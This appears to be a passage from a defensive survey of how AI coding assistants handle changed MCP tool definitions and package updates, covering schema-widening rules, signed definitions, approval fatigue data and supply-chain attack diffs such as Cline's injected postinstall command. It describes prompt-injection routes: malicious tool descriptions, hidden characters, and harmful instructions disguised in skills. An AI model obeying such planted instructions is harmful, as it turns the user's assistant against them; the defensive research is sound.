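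Desktop Commander is an MCP server that lets an assistant run commands on the user's computer. In version 0.1.34, its `execute_command` tool accepted two arguments, the command and a time limit, and rejected any others. Version 0.1.35 added an optional third argument, `shell`, which specifies the *command interpreter*, the program that reads and runs the command. The release notes, *wonderwhy-er/DesktopCommanderMCP v0.1.35*, describe this as a convenience for people who switch between interpreters, and there is no reason to doubt that.

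Every old call still works, so a compatibility check finds no problem. But suppose a user lets the assistant run only a short list of commands, all of them safe in the usual interpreter. Because `shell` accepts any text, the assistant can now pick a program that the user never considered, and that program may treat the same command differently. The user's list still limits the wording of commands, but it no longer determines what they do.

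The new argument may remove most of the list's protection for users who rely on it, but users who already allow every command lose almost nothing, because a command can start another interpreter by itself.

### Arguments that carry authority

*SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2027), a paper accepted for a conference next February, uses the Desktop Commander update to introduce a rule that would have caught it. The rule checks the tool's *input schema*, the part of its definition that lists the arguments and the values each one accepts.

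They call an argument *authority-bearing* if its value can change what the tool acts on, where it sends data, whose account it uses or how it runs something. The `shell` argument and a web address to which a tool sends its results are both authority-bearing, but a limit on the number of search results is not.

An argument's name is a poor guide to its type. Ameur and colleagues wrote a program that guesses the type from the name, and compared its guesses with labels that two of them had assigned by hand, with a third settling disagreements. A quarter of the arguments the program flagged as carrying authority carried none, and it missed at least 40% of those that did, including one called `saveScript`.

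SchemaCaps treats every argument as authority-bearing unless the harness's own list marks it as harmless. The server cannot influence this classification, so an attacker gains nothing by giving a dangerous argument an innocent name. The drawback is that users also get questions about new search limits.

### The subset condition

SchemaCaps keeps an approval only if the authority-bearing values that the new version accepts are a subset of those that the old version accepted. In symbols, where A stands for the set of possible combinations of these values:

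A(new) ⊆ A(old)

Compatibility runs in the opposite direction, because it requires every call that was valid before to remain valid:

Calls(old) ⊆ Calls(new)

If a call leaves out an argument, SchemaCaps uses the schema's default value, or records "server decides" if there is no default. Before the Desktop Commander update, "server decides" was the only possible value for `shell`. Afterwards, the value could be "server decides" or any text, so the new set of possible values was not a subset of the old one.

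The next table applies both checks to that update and three invented ones.

| Update | Values before | Values after | Do old calls still work? | Does SchemaCaps ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optional `shell` added | Server decides | Server decides, or any text | Yes | Yes |
| `environment` gains an option | test | test, production | Yes | Yes |
| Required `recipient` added | Server decides | Any address | No | Yes |
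| Maximum `limit` lowered | 1 to 100 | 1 to 50 | Not all | No |

The condition covers combinations of arguments because checking each argument separately can miss a change. Suppose a tool requires either an `id` or a `full_path` to identify its target. A call can omit either one, but not both. If an update drops this requirement, a call can omit both and the server chooses the target, even though neither argument accepts anything new by itself.

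### How SchemaCaps decides

When a server sends a changed definition, SchemaCaps goes through these steps:

1. It suspends the tool if the server's name or the command that starts it has changed.
2. It suspends the tool if the harness's own list now marks as harmless an argument that used to count as authority-bearing.
3. It suspends the tool if the server's hints about it have become more serious, for instance because the server no longer describes it as read-only.
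4. It keeps the approval if the input schema is the same, even if the description has changed.
5. It suspends the tool if the old schema links several arguments, as in the `id` and `full_path` example, or if the schema contains a reference that it can't follow.
6. It suspends the tool if the update adds an argument that the old version would have rejected, makes an argument optional, lets it be empty or changes its default. It does the same if an argument disappears that was required or had a default, or if the tool starts to accept arguments that its schema doesn't name.
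7. It compares the accepted values of each remaining argument and suspends the tool unless the new values are a subset of the old ones.
8. If the update passes all these checks, SchemaCaps moves the approval to the new version and adds a signed entry to a log.

Steps 6 and 7 skip arguments on the harness's harmless list. While a tool is suspended, the model can't see or call it. The user can approve the new version, limit the values the assistant may use, or refuse. If the publisher later releases a version that stays within what the user approved, the tool becomes available again without asking the user.

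Step 4 is the weakest because SchemaCaps would have kept the approval in the earlier calendar example, where the publisher put a harmful instruction in the tool's description and left the schema unchanged. Step 3 also depends on the publisher's honesty, since a publisher planning a rug pull would leave the read-only hint in place.

### What is proved, tested and assumed

Ameur and colleagues used Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to show that if each version's values are a subset of the previous version's, the last version's values are a subset of the first's. An attacker therefore can't give a tool more power through many small, silently approved updates that each meet this condition.

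This is a fairly simple fact about sets, but it is harder to decide correctly whether one schema's values are a subset of another's. No program can do this for every possible schema, and the evidence on how well it works comes from tests. SchemaCaps uses an existing checker and asks the user when the checker fails, but the checker can also give a wrong answer. It approved a widened true-or-false setting in 4 of the researchers' 17 trials. They corrected this case and added a random search for calls that would disprove the checker's answer.

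They then generated 600 artificial schema changes, small enough for a program to work out the right answers by trying every value. Of these, 330 gave the tool more power. The version of SchemaCaps that the conference's reviewers had seen silently accepted 27 of the 330, mostly because it overlooked removed arguments, which left the choice to the server. The corrected version accepted none of them, and none of another 333 in a second set. But the same generator made both sets, so both could miss the same kinds of change. The corrected version also asked for approval of 123 of the 270 changes that added no power.

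The proof's conclusion about real effects depends on the assumption that the server never does more than the argument values permit. SchemaCaps also relies on an untampered harness and on its list of harmless arguments being correct.

### How many requests each rule produces

To measure the burden, Ameur and colleagues collected 604 releases of 39 public MCP servers, published between January 2025 and September 2026. Across the 565 updates from one release to the next, tools' input schemas changed 1,197 times.

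Of those changes, 580 were compatible with old calls, and 412 of these widened something. At least 76 added or widened an argument that people judged authority-bearing. A harness with a compatibility rule would have let all 412 through without telling the user.

The next table compares the rules as applied to tools that existed both before and after an update. Each approval request covers one tool. Third-party servers come from outside the official MCP collection.

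| Rule | Requests | Per update | Per third-party update | Changes to the definition that it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | 0 | 0 | All of them |
| Compatibility | 617 | 1.1 | 2.6 | New powers that leave old calls working; rewritten descriptions |
| SchemaCaps | 645 | 1.1 | 2.7 | Rewritten descriptions |
| Pin the input schema | 1,197 | 2.1 | 4.9 | Rewritten descriptions |
| Pin the whole definition | 2,004 | 3.5 | 8.3 | None |

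Every rule except "never ask" also produces a request for each new tool, which adds another 907, or 1.6 per update.

The compatibility rule and SchemaCaps produce almost the same number of approval requests, but for different changes. At least 333 of the 617 compatibility requests concerned tools that had only become more restricted. A warning that old calls may fail is useful to a developer, but as a security rule, compatibility misses the changes that matter most.

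SchemaCaps makes 1,359 fewer approval requests than pinning the whole definition, but more than half of that reduction (807 requests) comes from ignoring changes to titles and descriptions alone, and that text could contain an attack. If SchemaCaps also required approval for those changes, it would make at least 1,450 requests, only about a quarter fewer than the full pin.

Servers also differed widely, which the averages don't show. For the official servers, pinning the whole definition produced only about one request every three updates, so a harness could use the strictest rule there with few interruptions. The name-guessing program flagged 84 compatible changes, all in six third-party servers, and two of those servers accounted for 62. One of the two, a phone-automation server, had added file-path arguments to 37 tools. Under any of these rules, a harness could reduce interruptions by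 covering all the tools in such an update with a single request.

A much simpler rule does nearly as well: the harness asks for approval unless every call the new version accepts was already valid under the old one. This rule produced 693 requests and silently accepted 22 changes that SchemaCaps would have sent for approval. SchemaCaps classified 7 of these as real gains in power and could not classify the other 15. A harness maker with no rule could reasonably start with this one.

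### How Chrome handles the same problem

Google's Chrome browser has long had such a rule for its extensions. If an update needs more access than the user has granted, Chrome disables the extension until the user accepts the change, according to *Extension Permissions* from Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome.

When an extension updates, Chrome compares the warnings users would see rather than the underlying permissions. If the extension can already read the user's full browsing history, a new permission to see the most visited sites adds no warning, so Chrome doesn't ask for approval again. Google can do this because it defines the permissions and writes a warning for each. MCP publishers define their own arguments, so a harness has no ready-made warning to explain what an argument such as `shell` allows.

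Chrome also keeps a record of every permission the user has granted. If an extension drops a permission in version 2 and restores it in version 3, a user who accepted it in version 1 doesn't have to approve it again. SchemaCaps would require fresh approval, because it replaces the approved schema with the narrower one after each silent update. That seems safer for AI tools, since users may have changed their other settings in the meantime, but it produces more approval requests.

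### What current assistants do

On 30 September 2026, Ameur and colleagues surveyed eight products: three toolkits for building MCP software, four applications and one security scanner. They ran four of the eight against a test server that changed its file-reading tool during a session. The new version dropped a restriction on which files the tool could read and added an argument for a web address, but kept the same name and description.

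None of the eight was seen or documented to ask for approval again when a tool's accepted inputs widened.

| Product | What happens when the schema widens | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| MCP toolkit for TypeScript | Uses the new definition | Test and source code |
| MCP toolkit for Python | Uses the new definition | Test and source code |
| Vercel's AI toolkit | Uses the new definition; an optional check reports "changed" | Test and source code |
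| VS Code | Keeps the approval under the tool's name | Source code |
| Claude Code | Refreshes the tools; permission rules match names | Documentation |
| Claude Desktop | Could not be determined | Documentation |
| Cursor | Could not be determined | Documentation |
| mcp-scan | No warning, because it hashed only the description | Test and source code |

It is slightly unfair to criticise the toolkits for not asking users to approve changes, since they are components for other developers to build with and have no users of their own. But a developer who wants to ask for approval has to detect the change first, and only Vercel's toolkit includes a check for this. Its code, which Socket shows, hashes each tool's title, description and input schema and compares the result with a saved copy, so it can't distinguish a new capability from a corrected spelling mistake.

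The draft specification of the Model Context Protocol allows a server's list of tools to change over time and recommends that servers announce such changes. Its list of security duties for clients includes confirming sensitive operations, but not asking for fresh approval when a tool's definition changes.

ChatGPT, which the survey didn't cover, is stricter in company workspaces. According to OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT*, an administrator's approval creates a "frozen" snapshot of a server's tools and inputs. If the publisher changes them, ChatGPT keeps using the snapshot until an administrator reviews a diff of the changes and publishes them. In a case like Desktop Commander's, the assistant would presumably continue without `shell`, and the old calls would still work.

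This is better than suspending the tool, because people can keep working until the update is reviewed. But ChatGPT does not notify administrators that an update needs review, so they may find out only when calls start to fail.

Legitimate corrections are also delayed. In *How to surface mcp server updates for an existing plugin*, a developer, jbrodriguez, describes changing one tool description in a published ChatGPT plugin and finding that the change never appeared. A forum reply explains that ChatGPT also stores published plugins' tool descriptions as a reviewed snapshot. The same delay would have kept the malicious calendar description from reaching the model.

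### Signed tool definitions

A harness that detects a changed tool definition still can't determine whether the publisher or an impostor changed it. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, June 2025) proposes that publishers sign every tool definition and include in it a version number and the permissions the tool needs.

The harness first checks the signature and rejects the tool if it is invalid. What happens next depends on the version:

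- If the tool is new to the user, the harness asks for approval.
- If the version is newer than the approved one, it asks again.
- If the version is the same, it compares the definition's hash with the one it saved at approval. It asks again if they differ.
- If the version is older, the harness follows a policy set in advance, which may allow the tool, show a warning or block it.

After each approval, the harness saves the version, hash and permissions for the next comparison. If the publisher of the calendar tool had changed the description but kept the old version number, the harness would have detected the change because the hashes would have differed.

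ETDI treats every new version alike, so it would probably produce at least as many requests as pinning whole definitions, which produced about 3.5 per update in the SchemaCaps pilot. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that designers would have to make repeated approvals bearable, and that the system is useful only if many publishers and harness makers adopt it. Publishers would also have to look after signing keys.

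A more modest proposal, SEP-1766, would make each MCP server publish a content hash for every tool. MCP Hangar's *ADR-004* (2026), a design note from a project that builds MCP security software, lists the proposal as open on 1 May 2026. The harness would still have to keep its own copy of the approved hash, since a dishonest server could publish a new one. MCP Hangar chose to have an administrator approve each hash instead of automatically trusting the first one seen.

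### Changes behind an unchanged definition

Under all these rules, a server can still change what a tool does without changing its definition. Bhatt and colleagues describe a tool for changing the desktop wallpaper that is altered on the server so that it also uploads financial documents, while its version number stays at 1.0. To address such cases, ETDI includes a hash of the tool's *API contract*, a formal description of the requests that the underlying service accepts. But the wallpaper service could accept the same requests as before and still steal the files. ETDI would help here only if something on the user's machine also enforced the tool's permissions and kept it out of the documents folder.

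Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, found the same gap in ordinary releases. DBHub, an MCP server for databases, has a read-only mode. In version 0.22.2, one call changed the database even in that mode, but version 0.22.6 rejects it. The relevant definition is the same in both versions. The newer version is safer here, but a harness that compares definitions would also not detect an operator's rollback to the older one.

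What a call does can change while the user is deciding whether to approve it. When a call to GitHub's MCP server creates a project without specifying who can see it, version 1.4 makes the project private and version 1.3 makes it public. Kim and Kang had a model prepare such a call for version 1.4, then switched the server to version 1.3 before the call ran. The server tried to create a public project.

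Their remedy ties each waiting call to the server version whose definition the model had read. Another version may run the call only if analysis of its source code had shown that the call would have an acceptable effect, and the harness had already chosen that version as a replacement when the model made the call. In a test with six waiting calls, this system completed the three that would stay private and blocked the three that would become public. Requiring the exact old version blocked all six, while approving the whole new release let all six through. The method needs the server's source code, so it can't help with a closed service on someone else's computer.

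For those services, a harness can test what the tool returns. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) records a tool's answers to a set of test inputs when the user approves the tool. Later, the harness repeats a random, secret selection of the tests, ignores details such as timestamps, and refuses the tool if the answers differ too much from the recorded ones.

Over eleven weeks of repeated tests on 16 real servers, 7 of 59 tools began giving different answers although their version pins had not changed. Some of these changes may have been harmless, but comparing definitions or version numbers would not have revealed any of them. In a trial with an assistant, the checks reduced the number of tasks that received false tool results from 15 out of 16 to 9.

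The method therefore protected six of the 16 tasks and failed to protect nine. It fails if the tool was already malicious when the harness recorded its answers, or if the harmful behaviour appears only with inputs that nobody tests. Tools that send messages or delete files are also awkward to test, because running the test has real effects. A tool that returns the right answer while secretly sending a copy of the user's data elsewhere would pass every time.

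## How reliable human approval is

The previous section's rules for when to ask a person about a change do little good if that person approves everything, and users of AI assistants approve nearly every request. The value of an approval depends mostly on what the person can see and how many requests they have already answered.

### Three approvals for one update

Before an update runs on a user's machine, a maintainer normally accepts a change to the source code, a release manager publishes a version built from that code, and the user installs it. People use the word "approved" for all three decisions, so it is easy to overlook when a project skips one.

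In the Amazon Q attack, nobody separately decided whether to release the outsider's code, because AWS's release process included it automatically. Getting code into the project was therefore enough to get it published. Users with automatic updates didn't decide whether to install it either. Requiring a release manager's approval would have helped only if the manager had reviewed the changes since the previous version.

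Cline's attacker avoided the first decision by publishing directly to npm, so a maintainer who carefully reviewed every change to Cline's source code would have seen nothing unusual. A project needs both checks because each can catch attacks that bypass the other.

The user usually knows the least of the three, often little more than a name and a version number. But the user's decision is the only one that a dishonest publisher doesn't control. The US National Security Agency warns in its guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), that users of MCP servers often don't get to decide again after the first installation.

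### Two-person approval

*Separation of duties* means dividing a sensitive job so that nobody can complete it alone. In a bank, one employee might enter a large payment and another release it. A software project can prevent the author of a change from accepting it, and require somebody else to publish the release. *Two-person approval* applies the same idea to a single step, which goes ahead only if two people agree.

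Requiring a second approver forces an attacker to control two accounts, and the second person may notice something the first missed. Even a quick check can help. If Nx had required a second approver for Nx Console, that person could probably have stopped the attack by asking whether anyone had planned a release, without reading any code.

The rule that a second person must approve each change does not work if someone can bypass it. An administrator may be able to override it, or an automated account may have permission to add code directly. The author might also alter a change after the second person approves it, so approval should lapse whenever the content changes. A project with only one maintainer can't follow the rule, so its users have to rely on a reviewer elsewhere, such as at their employer.

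### What a second reviewer adds

If two reviewers each miss 40% of harmful changes and their mistakes are independent, 16% of harmful changes (40% of 40%) get past both. Adding the second reviewer therefore cuts misses by 60%.

Reviewers often make the same mistakes. Suppose two reviewers read the same summary of each change, and in 20 of every 100 harmful changes the summary misleads them both. Each also misses a quarter of the other 80 for unrelated reasons, such as tiredness, which brings each reviewer's total to 40. Both miss the 20 with misleading summaries, plus a quarter of a quarter of the other 80, which is 5. So 25 harmful changes get past both reviewers, compared with 16 if their mistakes were independent.

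In general, if a share *s* of harmful changes fools both reviewers for the same reason, and each independently misses a share *q* of the rest, the share that both miss is

s + (1 − s) × q²

The table keeps each reviewer's own miss rate at 40%.

| Harmful changes that fool both for the same reason | Harmful changes that both miss |
|---|---|
| 0% | 16% |
| 10% | 20% |
| 20% | 25% |
| 30% | 31% |
| 40% | 40% |

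In the last row, the second reviewer adds nothing. Trust in the author can have the same effect as a shared summary. If both reviewers skim changes from a respected colleague, an attacker who steals that colleague's account gets past both. So does the colleague if they turn dishonest, as the maintainer of XZ Utils did. A third reviewer with the same habit wouldn't help. It would be better to give the second reviewer different information, for instance by having them read the code before they see the summary or the author's name.

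### How often reviewers notice security flaws

*Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) tested how well developers spot security flaws during code review. The researchers asked 150 people, most of them software engineers, to review 160 lines of code for registering users on a website. They had planted two flaws in it. The code wrote passwords and email addresses to an error log, and it protected passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break.

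| Instructions to the reviewer | Found the leak into the log | Found the outdated method |
|---|---|---|
| Review the code | 1 of 33 | 7 of 33 |
| Look for security problems | 19 of 41 | 25 of 41 |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 16 of 35 | 20 of 35 |
| The same, with a 7-item checklist chosen for this code | 19 of 41 | 28 of 41 |

Asking reviewers to look for security problems raised their detection rate from 3% to 46% for the first flaw and from 21% to 61% for the second. Giving them a checklist did not significantly improve detection further, although both checklists contained items that pointed to the planted flaws.

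A better instruction may therefore help more than a second reviewer. If two people reviewed the code without the security instruction and made independent mistakes, at least one would find the first flaw about 6% of the time and the second about 38% of the time. A single reviewer who received the instruction found each flaw more often.

One participant who missed the outdated method had assumed that a separate security assessment would follow. Two reviewers who both make this assumption will miss the same changes, and a formal second approval could encourage it.

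Real attacks are probably harder to spot than the flaws in this experiment. Braz and colleagues planted ordinary mistakes in a short piece of code, whereas an attacker would try to hide the harmful part, possibly among thousands of lines. The participants may also have been unusually conscientious, since more than two thirds of the people who opened the experiment never finished it. But maintainers know their own project, so they may be suspicious of an unexpected change that a stranger would not question.

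### Approval fatigue

Users of AI assistants make many more decisions than code reviewers, usually while trying to do something else. *Approval fatigue* is the tendency to stop paying attention after too many requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* cites it as a reason to show fewer prompts and reports that users accepted 93% of prompts. Anthropic's later article *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%.

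Users could accept 97% of commands and still be reviewing them carefully. If one command in a thousand were harmful, a perfect reviewer would accept 99.9% of commands. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval, which suggests they pay more attention to larger decisions. But they may reject a plan because they prefer a different design, so this figure doesn't measure how well they spot danger.

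Anthropic commissioned an experiment in which 1,053 paid professional testers worked on coding tasks without knowing which behaviour the experiment measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it. The rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

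Fatigue is the obvious explanation for this decline, although the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it used the study to justify replacing most prompts with *auto mode*, in which an AI model checks the assistant's actions. But even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would miss more than half.

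Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. According to Anthropic's figures, the testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. They would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been independent of auto mode's, so the commands that got past the automated check were apparently harder for people to recognise too. Requiring both approvals would have raised the share of blocked commands only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

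People might judge updates better than the single commands tested in the experiment. An update rarely has to interrupt anyone, because the old version usually keeps working while the user decides. A harness could save up its approval requests and present them together when the user has time, except for urgent security fixes.

Frequent prompts also lead people to switch them off. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts disabled. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported cases of AI agents damaging users' files. In 80 of those 105, the user had set the agent to act without asking.

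### Showing people what they are approving

In 31 of those reports, the user did get a prompt, but it gave too little information. For example, the command `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code is in the script. An installation command similarly names a package without showing what it contains. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in real products show only a raw command on a single line.

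Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, measured how much a better approval screen helps reviewers. They divided 80 volunteers into four groups, each with a different screen, and asked every volunteer to judge 12 actions proposed by an AI agent, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one example, the user wants to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent proposes to send a file built from the full invoices. The recipient and file name look fine, so a reviewer has to know where the file's contents came from to spot the violation.

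| What the screen shows | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

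More information clearly helped, but decisions took about twice as long. The last screen's advantage over the full log is less certain, because the estimated range included no difference. Even with the best screen, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe actions. They may have been more suspicious than ordinary users, since half the actions they saw were unsafe, whereas harmful updates are rare.

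Hossain and colleagues linked every claim about an action's effect to the recorded events behind it, because people tend to rely too much on a summary they can't check. A summary of an update should likewise link to the changed lines.

An approval screen may not show everything the model or the computer receives, as with the hidden characters in AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025). The remedy is to display exactly what the person is approving. Model Context Protocol's *MCP client security requirements for local server*, a proposed addition to the protocol, would require an assistant to show the complete installation command, with all its arguments, before running it.

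The exact content of an update also includes the new text and files. The harness should save a hash of the content it displayed and install only a matching copy. Otherwise, the publisher could replace the update between the user's approval and the download.

### Approving every change or only risky ones

The main argument for having a person approve every change is that any method of sorting changes will make mistakes, and if it classifies a harmful change, such as a malicious tool description, as safe, nobody will review that change.

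The argument for asking people to approve only risky changes is that they have limited attention. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the system blocks forbidden actions, approves low-risk ones automatically and sends the rest to a person. The system sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether someone could undo that damage.

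Anthropic's experiment gives a rough idea of how accurate the sorting has to be. Suppose a user who sees every change catches 5% of the harmful ones, as the testers did after 50 prompts, while a user who sees only a few changes catches 17% of the harmful ones shown. Asking for approval only on risky changes then catches more harmful ones overall if the system flags more than 5/17, or about 29%, of them. A reasonable sorting rule should manage that. But sorting can't make up for an inattentive reviewer, because even if the system flagged every harmful change, the user would still approve 83% of them.

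Sorting requests may bring no benefit if there are few of them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying travel insurance. One group had to approve every action. For a second group, a model approved eight harmless actions and passed the other ten to the participants, including all seven that went too far.

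The first group blocked 59.6% of the seven actions and the second blocked 53.9%, so reducing the number of prompts from 18 to 10 did not make people noticeably more careful. Eighteen prompts were probably too few to tire anyone. Participants may also have allowed some of the extra actions because they welcomed them, not because they were careless. For example, 88% of the first group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight.

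A third group set a rule in advance for each of four kinds of action: "allow", "ask" or "never". They blocked only about 40% of the seven actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they usually said yes when the assistant asked. Setting rules in advance therefore didn't solve the problem, since users mostly put off the decision.

The better policy depends on how many requests a user would get. Someone who uses only official MCP servers can reasonably approve every change, but third-party servers would produce 8.3 requests per update under the strictest rule in the SchemaCaps pilot. People took 33 seconds per request with the best screen in Hossain and colleagues' study, so each update would take more than four and a half minutes to review, and most individuals would soon stop reading. A company can instead have one administrator review each update properly for all its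 staff.

### Official guidance

Government security agencies have mostly recommended basing human approval on risk. The main joint guidance is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA (2026), one of the two American agencies involved, announced it on 1 May.

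The agencies recommend human approval before an AI agent takes any action that has a high impact or is hard to reverse. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions these are. Otherwise, an attacker who has manipulated the agent could also get it to classify a harmful action as routine. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated its advice to keep human approval for high-impact or sensitive actions.

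The joint guidance's examples of actions that need approval are system resets, connections to outside networks and the deletion of critical records. Installing software is not among them, although the agencies list agents that load new packages as a risk. They also recommend judging each action by its likely impact and whether it can be reversed. An installation from an unfamiliar source should need approval by both criteria, since malware can keep running after the user removes the program that installed it, as happened with the tampered Claude Code extension. A routine update from a familiar publisher is harder to classify, and organisations have to decide for themselves.

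The agencies recommend an approved list of tool names and versions that someone regularly checks. If a company enforces such a list, an agent can't use a new version until a person has added it. That person can review the version when no task is on hold, which avoids much of the pressure to click "yes". But the company has to keep the list up to date, or its staff will miss security fixes.

The agencies also suggest that several AI agents could approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a human should approve too when the stakes are high. The arithmetic for two reviewers also applies here. Agents that use the same model and read the same summary will probably make many of the same mistakes, so three of them may catch few more problems than one would.

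## Reviewing the differences between versions

People make better decisions about an update when they can see exactly what will change. With a diff, reviewers only have to judge what is new since a version already in use, not the whole program. For a small update, this can take less than a minute.

### What changed in Cline 2.3.0

After the February 2026 attack, Cline compared the unauthorised version 2.3.0 with the previous release, 2.2.3, file by file. The main program file had the same SHA-256 hash in both, and every other file matched except one. The exception was `package.json`, the file in which an npm package lists its name, version, dependencies and scripts. In simplified form, this was the whole diff:

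```
- "version": "2.2.3"
+ "version": "2.3.0"
+ "postinstall": "npm install -g openclaw@latest"
```

The new version number is normal, although by convention a change in the middle number announces new features, and the program had none.

The last line is a command that npm ran automatically after installing Cline. It should have looked odd even to a reviewer who had never heard of OpenClaw. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research which found that only 2.2% of npm packages declare any installation script. The `-g` flag installs OpenClaw for use across the machine, not as a component of Cline, and `@latest` does not pin a version. Cline had worked without a second AI agent the day before, and the release did not explain why it now needed one.

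### Comparing the right things

Cline's source code never contained the added line, so the comparison has to use the packages that users download. Cline checked its earlier npm releases this way, comparing the files in each package with the source code they were supposed to come from.

Reviewers also need to check changes to dependencies. On 31 March 2026, an attacker used a maintainer's account to publish a malicious version of axios, an npm package for sending web requests with more than 100 million downloads a week. Tafani-Dereeper (2026) reports in *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT* that the source code in version 1.14.1 was identical to that in 1.14.0. The only meaningful change was a new dependency, `plain-crypto-js`, which none of the axios code used. That package ran an installation script, which downloaded a program for controlling the victim's computer remotely.

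A diff of axios alone would have shown an unfamiliar dependency, `plain-crypto-js`, but no malware. To find the malicious script, a reviewer had to open that package as well. The attacker had published a clean version of it about 18 hours before the malicious one so that the package would not look brand new. According to TrendAI's *axios npm package compromised* (2026), automated scanners flagged the malicious version within six minutes, 16 minutes before the axios release that pulled it in. npm could probably have prevented the attack by holding back new releases that depended on a flagged package.

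For an AI assistant, the reviewer also has to compare permissions and prose, such as the hooks in a plugin and the sentences in a skill. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) describes a skill for summarising data tables in which a malicious instruction is disguised as a validation step. A diff shows that instruction like any other new line. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) points out that the steps of a harmful procedure may be spread over several files, so the reviewer should read all the changed files together.

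### The XZ Utils backdoor

The best-known case of a release that differed from its visible source is XZ Utils, the compression tool that a trusted maintainer sabotaged in 2024. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, describes finding the backdoor by accident. Remote logins on a test system were using too much processor time, and a failed login took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3.

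Linux distributions usually build XZ from a *release archive*, a bundle of source files that the maintainer prepares for each version. The archives for versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 contained the backdoor. Checking their signatures did not expose it because, according to the project's original maintainer, Larhzu (2024), the saboteur, who used the name Jia Tan, had created and signed both archives.

Jia Tan had put most of the backdoor in the public source repository, disguised as compressed test files, but the line that activated it was only in the release archives. Someone reading the repository would have seen some unremarkable test data, and building XZ directly from it would have produced a program without the backdoor, as Freund (2024) explained in a later message.

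Comparing the archive with the repository would have exposed the extra line, but such comparisons also reveal many harmless differences. Imtiaz and Williams (2022), in *Are your dependencies code reviewed?*, examined 24,944 updates to the most downloaded packages in four registries. In 20.1% of the updates, and 34.7% of those on npm, they found at least one file missing from the repository. Many of these files were generated during the build, such as JavaScript converted from another language. A reviewer can't reasonably treat every such file as an attack, and generated code is hard to read.

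### Rebuilding a package from its source

*Reproducible builds* let reviewers check generated files without reading them. A build is reproducible if anyone who uses the same source code, tools and instructions gets a bit-for-bit identical file. An independent person can rebuild a release on a clean computer and compare the rebuilt file's hash with that of the published package. If the hashes match, nobody added anything between the source code and the package, and reviewers can concentrate on the source.

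The rebuild has to start from the repository. If two Linux distributions had both built XZ from the tampered archive, their results could have matched and both contained the backdoor. Comparing builds also can't detect malicious code in the repository itself, so Amazon Q 1.84.0 could have passed this check.

In *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026) tested how often a stranger can carry out this check by trying to rebuild 34,005 packages using only public information. The table covers packages without provenance attestations, and its last column is the product of the other two.

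| Registry | Rebuilds that finished | Finished rebuilds that matched | Matches among all packages tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crates.io (Rust) | 74.7% | 87.4% | 65% |
| RubyGems (Ruby) | 70.9% | 79.4% | 56% |
| PyPI (Python) | 49.1% | 64.6% | 32% |
| npm (JavaScript) | 50.9% | 52.9% | 27% |

These figures are generous because Solarin and colleagues accepted differences in timestamps and in certain files that don't run, and they left out packages with no public repository to rebuild from.

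Packages with attestations did better. On npm, 72.4% of their rebuilds finished, and 73.2% of those matched. But rebuilding the same packages without the attestations changed the share that matched by at most 3.6 percentage points in any registry. Projects that publish attestations apparently tend to have tidier build processes anyway.

A mismatch is weak evidence of an attack, since almost half of the finished npm rebuilds had one. The most common cause in a closer analysis was a build tool or dependency whose version had changed. For example, the developers of one Python package had built it with Cython 3.2.3, but the rebuild fetched 3.2.6 because nobody had pinned the version. Pinning build tools would make packages easier to check.

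Another remedy is to ignore harmless differences. In *No Snake Oil*, a study of popular Python releases, Dietrich and colleagues (2026) found that only 15.4% of one tool's rebuilds and 19.1% of another's were identical to the published package. They then wrote a program that ignores differences that should not affect what the code does. Among rebuilds that used the same source as the original, it accepted 60.2% of the first tool's and 78.9% of the second's as equivalent. The rules for such a program have to be narrow, because an attacker will try to hide changes among the differences it ignores.

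For now, checking a release against its source is probably most useful for packages that have matched before. If an assistant's last twenty releases matched their source and the next one doesn't, somebody should find out why before installing it.

### How much dependency code anyone reviews

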